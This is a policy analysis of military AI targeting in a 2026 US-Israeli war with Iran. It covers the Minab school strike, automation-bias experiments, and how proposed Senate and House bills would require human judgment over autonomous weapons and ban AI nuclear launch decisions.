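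| About 40 days | United States and Israel | About 17,000 targets | 3 minutes 23 seconds | Rudaw |

Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, put the combined American and Israeli total at around 4,000 targets in the first four days. WDEF, an American broadcaster, reported that this was more than the coalition against the Islamic State had hit in its first six months. The first day was not unique, as Israel had announced 1,600 targets in Lebanon in 24 hours in September 2024, according to Airwars.

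A rate of 1,000 targets a day is about one every 86 seconds. That interval measures the output of a whole organisation, not the time someone had to decide each strike. A car factory can finish a car every minute even if each car takes a day to build.

If 50 teams reviewed targets around the clock, each working on a different one, they would have 1,200 hours of team time a day, or 72 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Five teams would have about seven minutes per target. Most of the fixed targets hit on the first day had been on the list since before the war, so much of the work on them could have been finished earlier.

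For the same reasons, the totals do not show that the review was adequate. Years of preparation help only if somebody keeps the file up to date, and the final recheck still has to fit into a day or two. To judge the review, an outsider would need to know how many people did those rechecks and what they looked at. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators had "exceedingly small" windows to review the intelligence (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). That is compatible with Cooper's statement, because a person can make the final decision after a very brief review. The Senate bills of 2026 do not specify how much time a reviewer needs either.

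Time pressure may matter more later in a war, because targets found during the fighting have had less preparation and so depend more on the last check. By July, Cooper had told officials in Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, Axios reported. But in the first 38 days, at least, the average pace was about a third of the first day's, which would have left more time for each target.

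### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. FCNL's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), an article from a Quaker lobbying group, puts the death toll at no fewer than 168 people, and Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died.

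An initial American military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible, Reuters reported on March 5. Bellingcat, a research group that works from public sources, then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation, but President Trump continued to deny US responsibility. "I don't think it was us," he said on June 24 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

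Egypt Independent reported that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command then held on to it. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version within a week. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the department planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. They were still unreleased on November 26, more than three weeks after the vote.

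No official finding has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and most of what is known about its cause comes from unnamed sources. Their accounts overlap but are not identical:

- Officials who prepared the target appear to have used out-of-date intelligence, according to Reuters.
- One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been identified as a factory and was an approved target.
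- The military missed a note that the site was a school, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.
- Commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, according to reports that Just Security cites.

Much of the early coverage was about whether Claude had picked the school. Baker objects that the targeting ran on Maven, which hardly anyone was discussing. Albergotti's sources blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but analysts did not recognise what the changes meant. Either the analysts missed public information about the school or it never reached the targeting database.

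Later press reports, which O'Connor summarises, added over-reliance on AI as a cause. That need not contradict Albergotti, because Maven could have worked as designed and presented an old record accurately while officers assumed that any target in the system must be sound. Over-reliance on AI remains an allegation until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

If the building was an approved target, requiring a person to approve every strike would not have saved the school, because people did approve this one. Another reviewer would also have added little if they saw the same outdated file. A separate source of information might have helped, such as a recent image or a telephone call to someone who knew the town. The school had its own website, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

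Fewer people were available to look for such information. Under a plan issued in August 2022, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, according to Lawfare. Just Security reports that the Trump administration then significantly cut the resources for assessing it. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

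The notice rules that Congress passed between 2023 and 2025 did not help the senators, because firing an ordinary missile at a target people had chosen required neither a senior review nor a waiver.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

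Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with a military population. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, was one of the three researchers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had either seven or ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail in a picture to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

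The study compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer the AI recommended | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
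| Did not switch in response to correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for judging human review, because the second also includes rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The cadets did much better, but they still followed about one in twelve of the AI's wrong recommendations.

The last row measures algorithm aversion, or rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the figures probably overstate how common it was. Given how the experiment assigned advice, the cadets would get about 524 easier rounds with AI advice by chance alone, very close to the 516 in the results. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were right from the start and kept an answer the AI agreed with.

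The cadets were also better placed to check a recommendation than most officers who review targets. They made their own judgment before seeing it, and the picture contained all the evidence they needed. With Maven, the software's suggestion may come first, and the evidence behind it can be spread over many sources. Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the software's suggestion would copy a useful feature of the experiment, but would slow the review somewhat.

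People deferred to AI much more in a study where they couldn't check its advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed civilian volunteers images in a simulated drone mission. The volunteers had to identify enemies and civilians from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants and task differed from those at West Point, so the comparison is loose, but the result fits the idea that reviewers need evidence they can check.

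Experience seems to help as well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers mostly civilian research, counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their usual work found weaker automation bias or none. These findings are encouraging for trained targeting officers, provided they have enough time to use their training.

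More accurate software does not solve the problem by itself. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If Maven is now right far more often than in its early tests, reviewers may be less likely to catch the mistakes it still makes.

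The West Point study tested only errors of commission. In at least some accounts, Minab looks more like an error of omission, because the file gave reviewers little reason to stop. The study also tested individuals, whereas officers work under orders. As the researchers acknowledge, if a military's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders who wrote them are at fault, and training the operators will not fix the problem.

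### Using AI to catch mistakes

People also make deadly mistakes without AI, sometimes by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Central Command told Airwars that there was "no indication" that AI was used in the targeting for a February 2024 strike that killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

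The 2022 civilian-harm plan instructed the Pentagon to use AI tools to reduce the risk of such mistakes. In a case like Minab, software could compare thousands of satellite images for new walls or playgrounds, which no small staff could do before a campaign on this scale. Some targeting experts want an automatic cross-check against public services such as Google Maps, which would send anomalies to a person. Unlike an error by an AI that proposes targets, a false alarm from these checks would not kill civilians, though it would take some time to resolve and might mean missing a military opportunity.

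Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This is a sensible response if the software adds a check, but a worse one if it replaces the people who would investigate an anomaly, as Zhang's account of the staff cuts suggests.

The case for AI as a safeguard is plausible, but it rests mainly on what such tools could have caught. Testing it would require comparing civilian harm from strikes planned with and without them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for harm-prevention features and so do not get them. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. AI that copies existing practice can repeat an unchecked assumption faster, and a military that does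 not assess its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are helping. Hudson notes that no Pentagon rule requires a pause or an independent audit after a strike that does grave harm to civilians.

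## Bills to write human control into law, 2026

For most of 2026, the main American limits on autonomous weapons were a directive that the Pentagon could rewrite and contract terms that it could refuse. Between March and June, senators introduced five bills that would write limits into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee then used large parts of them in its draft of the annual defence act.

### Five Senate bills

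Six Democratic senators introduced five bills between March and June. Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on March 17, two weeks after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 2, and Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 4. On June 8, Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act.

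| Bill | What does it require? | What does it exempt? | Who may waive it, and on what test? | Whom must they tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Appropriate human judgment and supervision when autonomous weapons use lethal force | Nothing of its own, but the 2023 directive's exemptions from review continue | The Secretary of Defense, in extraordinary circumstances, if the weapon errs no more often than trained operators | Congress, within 5 days after a waiver |
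| Gillibrand | No autonomous weapons outside a short list | Supervised defence of crewed sites and vehicles, interception of surface-to-air missiles, non-lethal force against equipment | Nobody in the executive, but Congress can approve a weapon by joint resolution | The defence committees, 30 days before fielding a listed weapon |
| Kelly | "Ultimate human responsibility", and certification of unsupervised weapons by the Pentagon's chief tester | Interceptors that keep human supervision | No waiver clause | The defence committees, in regular reports |
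| Schiff | An accountable commander with ultimate control, and approval by three senior officials | Mines, cyber capabilities, and fast defences that are unlikely to hurt anyone | No waiver clause | The armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees, twice a year |
| Coons-Reed | Appropriate human judgment, monitoring and two reviews | Mines, many supervised defences, and some weapons that nobody monitors | An Under Secretary can waive only the updated legal review, for a conflict or "compelling national interest" | The defence committees, before use of an exempt unmonitored weapon and in a yearly report |

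None of the bills would stop the Pentagon from adopting military AI. Slotkin's bill opens by declaring that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" it, and Coons and Reed would make it official policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy. Three of the five bills rely on the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying what level is appropriate.

### A waiver with an error-rate test

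Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Her office's press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), described this as a ban on killing "without human authorization". That phrase suggests that a person must approve each attack, which the bill does not require. The bill does add "supervision" to the directive's standard. An official would have trouble arguing that a weapon nobody can watch is appropriately supervised, though the word "appropriate" leaves some room for that argument.

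The Secretary of Defense could waive the ban for one weapon for up to a year, and could renew the waiver for up to another year. The Secretary could not delegate the decision, and would have to certify two things in writing to the defence committees:

- Extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver.
- The weapon is no more likely to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent" than trained human operators doing the equivalent job under equivalent conditions.

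This test is much harder to meet than the directive's "urgent military need", and its second part requires evidence. The notice to Congress would have to include test results, the area and period of intended use, and the procedures for switching the weapon off. Committee members receive none of this under the 2025 law on waiver notices. A substantial change to the weapon's software or targets would require a new notice.

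One weakness of the error test is that it measures how often a weapon errs, not how many errors it makes in total. Suppose trained operators attack the wrong target in 3 of every 100 engagements. A munition with the same rate would pass, but if it let the Army make ten times as many attacks, it would also hit ten times as many wrong targets. Another weakness is that the test counts only departures from what the commander intended. If a commander accepts a high risk to civilians, deaths within that risk don't count as errors.

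The Secretary would need one waiver to begin formal development of a weapon and another to field it, and each notice would have to contain results from realistic operational tests. Since engineers can hardly run such tests on a weapon they have not yet developed, the bill, read literally, would make the development waiver almost impossible to obtain, which was probably not the intention.

Apart from the ban, Slotkin's bill would require the Pentagon's use of AI in autonomous weapons to follow Directive 3000.09 "dated January 25, 2023". Because the bill names the date, that version would still apply even if the Pentagon issued a looser one. But the bill would also preserve the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the senior review in cases of urgent need. The Pentagon could therefore waive both the standard of human judgment and the review that checks whether a weapon meets it, and the review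 would be easier to waive.

### How Coons and Reed would review weapons

The Coons-Reed bill directs the Pentagon to categorise weapons by the "appropriate level of human judgment" they require, and defines two levels. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail, while Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk.

These are levels of risk. In their own summary of the bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) describe the scheme as scaling human oversight to the risk. But the bill's duties for weapons do not differ between the two levels. An official who learned that a munition belonged in Level 2 would still not know how much human judgment that level requires.

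The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would have to verify that a weapon passes a set of checks before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding. Most of the checks come from the 2023 directive, including those on human judgment, limits of time and place, risk to non-targets, and legal review. The first review would come earlier than it does now, because the directive does not cover prototypes.

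But the bill requires approval from only one official, while the directive requires it from three. The Under Secretary would have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding a system, but could overrule the Vice Chairman's objections. The Pentagon could drop the other members of the directive's panel and still comply with the statute, although the bill itself would not abolish the panel. If that happened, the Under Secretary would be the only reviewer left, and would sometimes be judging programmes from their own office, which is responsible for developing new military technology.

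In other ways the bill is stricter than current policy. An approval would last three years, after which the weapon would need another review. The director of operational testing would have to ensure realistic testing of every covered weapon, not just those the office already oversees. That is a large job for an office whose proposed budget the administration cut by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. The bill also has no general waiver for urgent need, and a directive cannot set aside a review that a statute requires.

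The bill allows only one waiver. The Under Secretary could "temporarily" waive the updated legal review before fielding if forces were deploying the system in response to a real-world conflict or for "compelling national interest". The waiver could last "for longer than one year". This may be a mistake for "no longer than", but the bill as drafted sets no maximum length.

Lawyers would still have completed a preliminary review, though possibly before anyone had built a prototype. Congress might not learn until the next yearly report that the later review had been skipped, because the duty to notify the committees within 30 days covers waivers under Directive 3000.09 or its successors, and this waiver would come from a statute.

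### Weapons that nobody monitors

Coons and Reed would require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, and operators to keep a means of switching off weapons that misbehave. Their bill then provides an exemption for weapons that a human operator does not continuously monitor. It has three conditions:

- The Secretary of Defense, after the full review, finds the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives with continuous human supervision.
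- The Secretary notifies the defence committees of the intended use.
- None of those committees objects within 30 days.

Two published descriptions of this exemption differ from the bill. Just Security describes the exempt weapons as ones that "involve continuous human supervision", but the bill uses that phrase for the alternatives to the exempt weapon, which is itself unsupervised. Coons and Reed's summary refers to a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold comparable to manned systems". The bill requires the weapon to be better than supervised systems, which may be unmanned, rather than comparable to manned ones.

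The comparison makes some sense, because requiring a supervisor would lead to more deaths if a machine really is safer without one. But the result depends on which weapons the Secretary compares. A new weapon could easily outperform an old supervised one with a poor record, and the bill does not require the Secretary to compare the new weapon with the best alternative or to give the committees the test results.

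Weapons exempt from the monitoring rule would also be exempt from the bill's requirements for a new review every three years and for testing by the director of operational testing, because both apply only to weapons that the general policy covers. The Pentagon would therefore have no statutory duty to recheck weapons that operate without human monitoring. The bill's separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply to them.

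### Can a committee veto a weapon?

The committees' power to object is the strongest congressional check in the Coons-Reed bill, but it is probably unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha*. That 1983 Supreme Court decision also undermined part of the War Powers Resolution.

Jagdish Chadha came to the United States from Kenya and stayed after his student visa expired. The Justice Department suspended his deportation under a statute that also let either house of Congress cancel a suspension by its own vote. The House canceled Chadha's in 1975. The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that one house could not do this alone, because when Congress changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislature, both houses must pass the measure and send it to the president, who can veto it.

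A committee's objection has neither of these features. It would change what the Secretary of Defense may legally do, even though only part of one house had acted. Coons and Reed could answer that if Congress may ban all unmonitored weapons, it should also be free to allow some on the condition that its committees agree. Justice Byron White made a similar argument in his *Chadha* dissent, and the majority rejected it.

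If a court struck down the committees' power to object, the more important question would be whether the rest of the exemption survived. In *Chadha*, the Supreme Court removed the legislative veto but left the Justice Department's power to suspend deportations in place. If a court treated this bill the same way, the Secretary could notify the committees, wait 30 days and use the weapon even if they objected, which would give the executive more freedom than Coons and Reed offered. A court might instead decide that Congress would not have allowed unmonitored weapons without the committees' power to object, and strike down the whole exemption. The bill does not specify which should happen.

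A court might never rule on the provision, because few people could show that it had injured them. A manufacturer could perhaps sue if a committee blocked its weapon, but a president could more simply ignore the committee's objection on the advice of government lawyers.

The objection could still carry political weight. Congress has continued to enact committee vetoes since 1983, and agencies often comply because the same committees write their budgets. For example, the Pentagon has long asked for committee approval before moving large sums between accounts. But the custom can fail when a president cares enough about the outcome. In March 2019 the Pentagon moved $1 billion towards a border wall over the objections of House committee leaders.

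Gillibrand's bill avoids the constitutional problem by requiring Congress to pass a law. It would ban the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons outside the listed classes. The Secretary could request an exception for a particular weapon or category, but could field it only if Congress enacted a joint resolution naming the system and its missions. In the request, the Secretary would have to explain why weapons with a human in the loop could not do the job. Approval would expire after three years.

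Under Gillibrand's bill, the president would need a majority in both houses, whereas under the War Powers Resolution a president can continue a war with the support of just over a third of one house. The bill would make a vote easier to get by forcing the resolution out of committee after 20 days and limiting Senate debate to 10 hours, which would prevent a filibuster. But an enemy could learn what to expect from a public law that names a new weapon and its missions. The process could also take weeks, which is a long time in a war, and the bill has no faster route.

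### Bills with no waiver clause

Schiff's and Kelly's bills have no waiver, but both leave other ways round their rules.

The Kelly bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's operational context, to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. This is more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", since an inspector could test whether the operator can stop the weapon. But the bill requires supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design", and all the requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The maker of a weapon designed without a radio link could argue that intervention was not appropriate given the design.

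The main protection would then be the director of operational testing, who would have to certify any weapon capable of attacking without supervision before the Pentagon could field it. Before certification, an independent team would have to try to jam and deceive the weapon. A significant software update would require another test. The director is better placed to judge these weapons than the Under Secretary in the Coons-Reed bill, because the testing office does not develop them.

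Schiff's bill is the strictest on responsibility for attacks. It would make a designated commander legally accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI had contributed, and require that commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". The bill would keep the directive's three reviewers, but remove the usual exemption for supervised defences of bases and crewed vehicles when those defences cover densely populated areas.

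Schiff's bill is unclear about weapons already in service. It would require the Secretary to "immediately cease all use" of any covered system that did not comply. Yet the remediation plan would include a justification, if any, for continued use, and another section would require twice-yearly reports on the legal justification for keeping noncompliant systems in the field. The Pentagon could argue that the reporting requirement implies a power to keep using such weapons, which would in practice be a waiver with no test to meet and no time limit.

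In July three House members, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett, introduced a simpler bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. The word "or" means that meeting the loosest of the three would be enough. The bill exempts missile defence and similar systems. It would also make the Pentagon report how far its procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would give both sides some evidence about the drawbacks of human control.

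### Targeting software

The bills deal mainly with weapons, but some of them also cover software that proposes targets.

Gillibrand's bill, which covers such software most directly, would require an official at the level of an Under Secretary or the Vice Chairman to approve AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, including AI that recommends targets. The responsible decision-makers would need access to the information behind a recommendation "to the extent technically feasible". The armed services committees would normally receive notice of each new category of such software 15 days before its first operational use, though in extraordinary circumstances the Secretary could notify them within 48 hours afterwards.

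The Coons-Reed bill requires reviews of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, but uses different levels for them. Software reaches Level 2 if it handles legally protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect the mission. A program like Maven might qualify on the second ground, but the test does not mention civilian deaths. The bill also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which could be read to exclude targeting software entirely. The wording is probably a drafting mistake, because that reading would defeat the purpose of covering AI capabilities.

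Beyer and colleagues propose the most concrete check. For the first five years, a commander or operator would have to verify each target with a second source not generated solely by AI. But an old record written by a person would satisfy the rule, so the rule might not have saved the school in Minab.

Just Security points out that the Senate bills don't specify how much time and information a reviewer needs, and do little about the pace of strikes. Schiff's bill comes closest, by providing that tests of a weapon "may include" whether its operators have enough time to exercise judgment. Just Security also objects that none of the bills deals with investigations after AI contributes to civilian harm. That is slightly too harsh, because Schiff's bill would require after-action reports on significant uses of AI, including an account of incidents that killed or injured civilians. Kelly's bill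 would also write a civilian-harm office into law.

### Bans on AI nuclear launch

Lawmakers agreed most widely on nuclear weapons. In 2023 Democrats Ed Markey, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck sought to ban AI from making launch decisions, and in 2024 Congress settled for a statement that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. Four of the five Senate bills of 2026, all but Kelly's, contain a binding ban. None of the four lets the Pentagon waive the ban, though Coons and Reed would let another statute override it.

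The bans cover different parts of the process. Coons and Reed would forbid using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch". Slotkin would forbid using it for the "execution" of a launch or detonation, which could cover software that carries out an order the president has already given. Gillibrand would also forbid using it to select nuclear targets. Schiff would forbid removing a human from the chain of decision-making for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions.

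The most plausible danger is that a president might rely on software to judge whether an attack is coming, since few officials want a computer to order a nuclear strike. Schiff's bill addresses this danger by requiring that a person remain part of that assessment. The Coons-Reed ban would let software alone produce the warning, as long as the president made the decision. But even Schiff's bill would not guarantee that the person had the time or evidence to question the software.

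### The Senate and House defence bills

Most bills about the Pentagon never reach a vote on their own, so their sponsors try to get them into the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its FY2027 draft on June 10, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. Arms Control Today reports that the draft largely follows their bill and takes substantial parts from Kelly's. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) attribute the language on human authority over lethal force to Kelly.

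The committee's Republican majority agreed to include the provisions in the base text, the version that members negotiate before voting on amendments. Slotkin saw this as evidence of bipartisan support, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. She called the limits she wanted "reasonable and not overly dictatorial", the online magazine Responsible Statecraft reported.

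Section 1647 of the Senate draft combines the two approaches. Personnel must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise ultimate human responsibility, which includes the ability to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force. The section would also:

- write the two-stage review into statute
- require records of how a system selected its targets
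- set up a repository of failures and near misses
- ban the use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

Section 1653 would require regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command.

The draft also bans lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". An autonomous weapon would remain lawful if it involved an appropriate level of human judgment, and the Pentagon would normally decide whether it did. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) therefore overstates the provision by presenting it as a ban on killer robots.

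Just Security considers this ban stronger than Slotkin's because it has no waiver. It is stronger in that respect, but the quoted wording omits Slotkin's "and supervision", the part that would be hardest to weaken through interpretation. Removing the waiver also achieves little unless the standard itself is firm. The ban's strength therefore depends largely on how it defines ultimate human responsibility and whether that definition includes Kelly's qualifying phrases.

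Just Security's account mentions no change to the Deputy Secretary's waiver in Directive 3000.09. If Section 1647 became law, the Pentagon could not use a directive to skip the reviews the statute required. It could still waive any part of the directive's procedure that the statute did not repeat, such as the approval of a second or third official.

The House version sets the subjects but leaves more of the rules to the Pentagon. Its Section 1524, which Jacobs proposed, would order another update of Directive 3000.09. The new directive would have to cover human responsibility and intervention, testing, training, and records that allow auditors to trace a decision. It would also have to sort systems into categories with different constraints. The White House had already ordered its own update of the directive.

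Section 1524 of the House bill goes further than the existing directive in one respect, by covering software "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. That would bring programs like Maven under the directive, a change close to what the CSIS researchers proposed.

### The loitering munition under each text

The Army's loitering munition from the earlier example hunts enemy fighters by itself once jamming cuts its radio link. The table illustrates the differences by showing whether the Army could field it with that capability.

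| Text | Could the Army field it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Probably only with a waiver | Nobody supervises the munition after the link fails |
| Gillibrand | Only if Congress passed a joint resolution | It attacks people and belongs to no listed class |
| Kelly | If the director of operational testing certified it | Nobody can intervene, but the bill requires that only where "appropriate" |
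| Schiff | No | Uncrewed systems that lose communications must not choose new targets |
| Coons-Reed | Only under the exemption for unmonitored weapons | Nobody can monitor it or switch it off |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Not during the first five years | Nobody could check each target against a second source |
| Senate Section 1647 | Probably not, unless Kelly's qualifying phrases survive | Nobody can supervise, intervene in or end the attack |
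| House Section 1524 | Unknown | The Pentagon would write the rule |

Slotkin's error test would be hard to apply to this munition. The Army would have to compare it with trained operators under "equivalent conditions", but a drone operator whose link is jammed cannot see or attack anyone. The fairest comparison may be with an operator whose link works. The munition would then have to recognise surrender as reliably as a person watching the video.

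Under the Coons-Reed exemption, the munition would have to be both safer and more reliable than a supervised alternative. It could easily be more reliable in completing its mission, since a supervised drone may be useless once the enemy jams it. But a supervised drone that flies home when it loses its link is safer for everyone on the ground. The Secretary would struggle to find the munition better on both counts, unless "safer" also covered the American soldiers it protected.

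The House members' bill would prohibit the munition under its five-year temporary rule. A commander's decision to launch might well count as human oversight of the decision to use the munition, but the check against a second source would be impossible because the commander would not know who the targets were. After the five years, the bill would probably allow the munition.

The bills also differ in how quickly the Army could act if war broke out. Under Slotkin's bill, the Secretary could sign a waiver and tell Congress within five days, if the test results were ready. Under the Coons-Reed bill, the Army would have to wait 30 days for the committees, and under Gillibrand's it would need a vote of both houses. Schiff's bill would offer no legal route unless the Army could persuade a court that a munition is not an "unmanned platform", the bill's term.

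Under the strict bills, soldiers facing heavy jamming might lose the use of many of their drones. The loss would be limited, because all five Senate bills would still allow a munition that lost its link to fly back or continue to a target its operator had already chosen. The Army would lose only the munition's ability to pick new targets by itself.

### The text of December 8

In October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to include strong safeguards on military AI in the final defense authorization act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). On December 8, the House Armed Services Committee released what it presented as the final bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* gives the bill's length as 4,110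 pages (Smith, 2026).

The bill was not yet law. The House Rules Committee, which sets the terms for a floor vote, was due to meet the next day. Smith wrote that the House and Senate had agreed on the bill's Space Force budget but appeared to be "on different paths". The Senate wanted to combine the defence act with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded after that Friday. The negotiators may therefore have settled much of the defence policy but not how to pass it.

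Whether Sections 1647, 1653 and 1524 survived is also unconfirmed. The early titles of the released bill include sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy in uncrewed vessels, but the Senate and House provisions on human control came from later titles. Searching for the old section numbers would not settle this, because negotiators often renumber provisions. An earlier House Armed Services Committee draft listed the autonomy policy update as Section 1513, apparently the provision that later became Section 1524.

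The bill refers to a joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators normally explain what they kept, changed or dropped. The details to check on human control are whether the ban applies to weapons nobody supervises, how many officials must approve a weapon, and whether a committee's objection has any legal effect.

Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year since 1961, so some version is likely to become law. Any separate bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have the majority in both houses, but Trump could still veto it.

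## Whether executive discretion weakens democratic oversight

Even a defence act with no waiver clause would let Pentagon officials decide how much human judgment is "appropriate" for a weapon. Lawyers, officers and campaigners disagree about whether such discretion weakens democratic oversight, meaning the ability of voters and their representatives to find out, and change, how a government uses force.

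### What legislators can find out

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, has made the fullest case that AI weakens oversight. Her 2025 book calls national security AI a "double black box", an idea she summarises in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The first box is official secrecy, which hides most of what defence and intelligence agencies do. The second is the software, whose users and even programmers generally cannot tell why it made a particular recommendation. A legislator with a security clearance may get past the secrecy and still find that officials cannot explain what the software did.

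Deeks assumes that Congress gets most of its information from the agencies it oversees, and that those agencies understand AI less well than their older tools. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, offers evidence for the second assumption. The staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, interviewed many officials who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Government lawyers can ask a human planner to justify a strike, but they find it harder to learn which factors an algorithm used. This gives engineers more influence, because they choose which outcomes the software prioritizes.

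In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) argues that members of Congress may not know how much autonomy a weapon had or what made it fail, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, questioned whether AI that is generally accurate differs in kind from the techniques intelligence agencies already use in secret. His point applies fairly well to weapons, because a senator can ask how often a missile hits the wrong target without understanding how its seeker works.

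But the senator does need the test results, which the waiver notices Congress now receives do not have to include. For waivers, secrecy is therefore a larger obstacle than the opacity of neural networks. It is also easier to remove, since Congress can require the Pentagon to hand over test data but cannot make neural networks explainable by law.

### Rules that officials can waive

John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, objects to letting the executive exempt itself from a rule. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, he accepts that national security bills often include waivers, but says he would rather have Congress vote to allow each weapon system that could kill civilians with little or no human intervention. Without such a vote, the only limits on a waiver are the executive's own findings and a duty to report them.

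In the same article, the anthropologist Roberto González went further, calling the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole likely to make such a law meaningless and asking what penalty anyone would face for breaking it.

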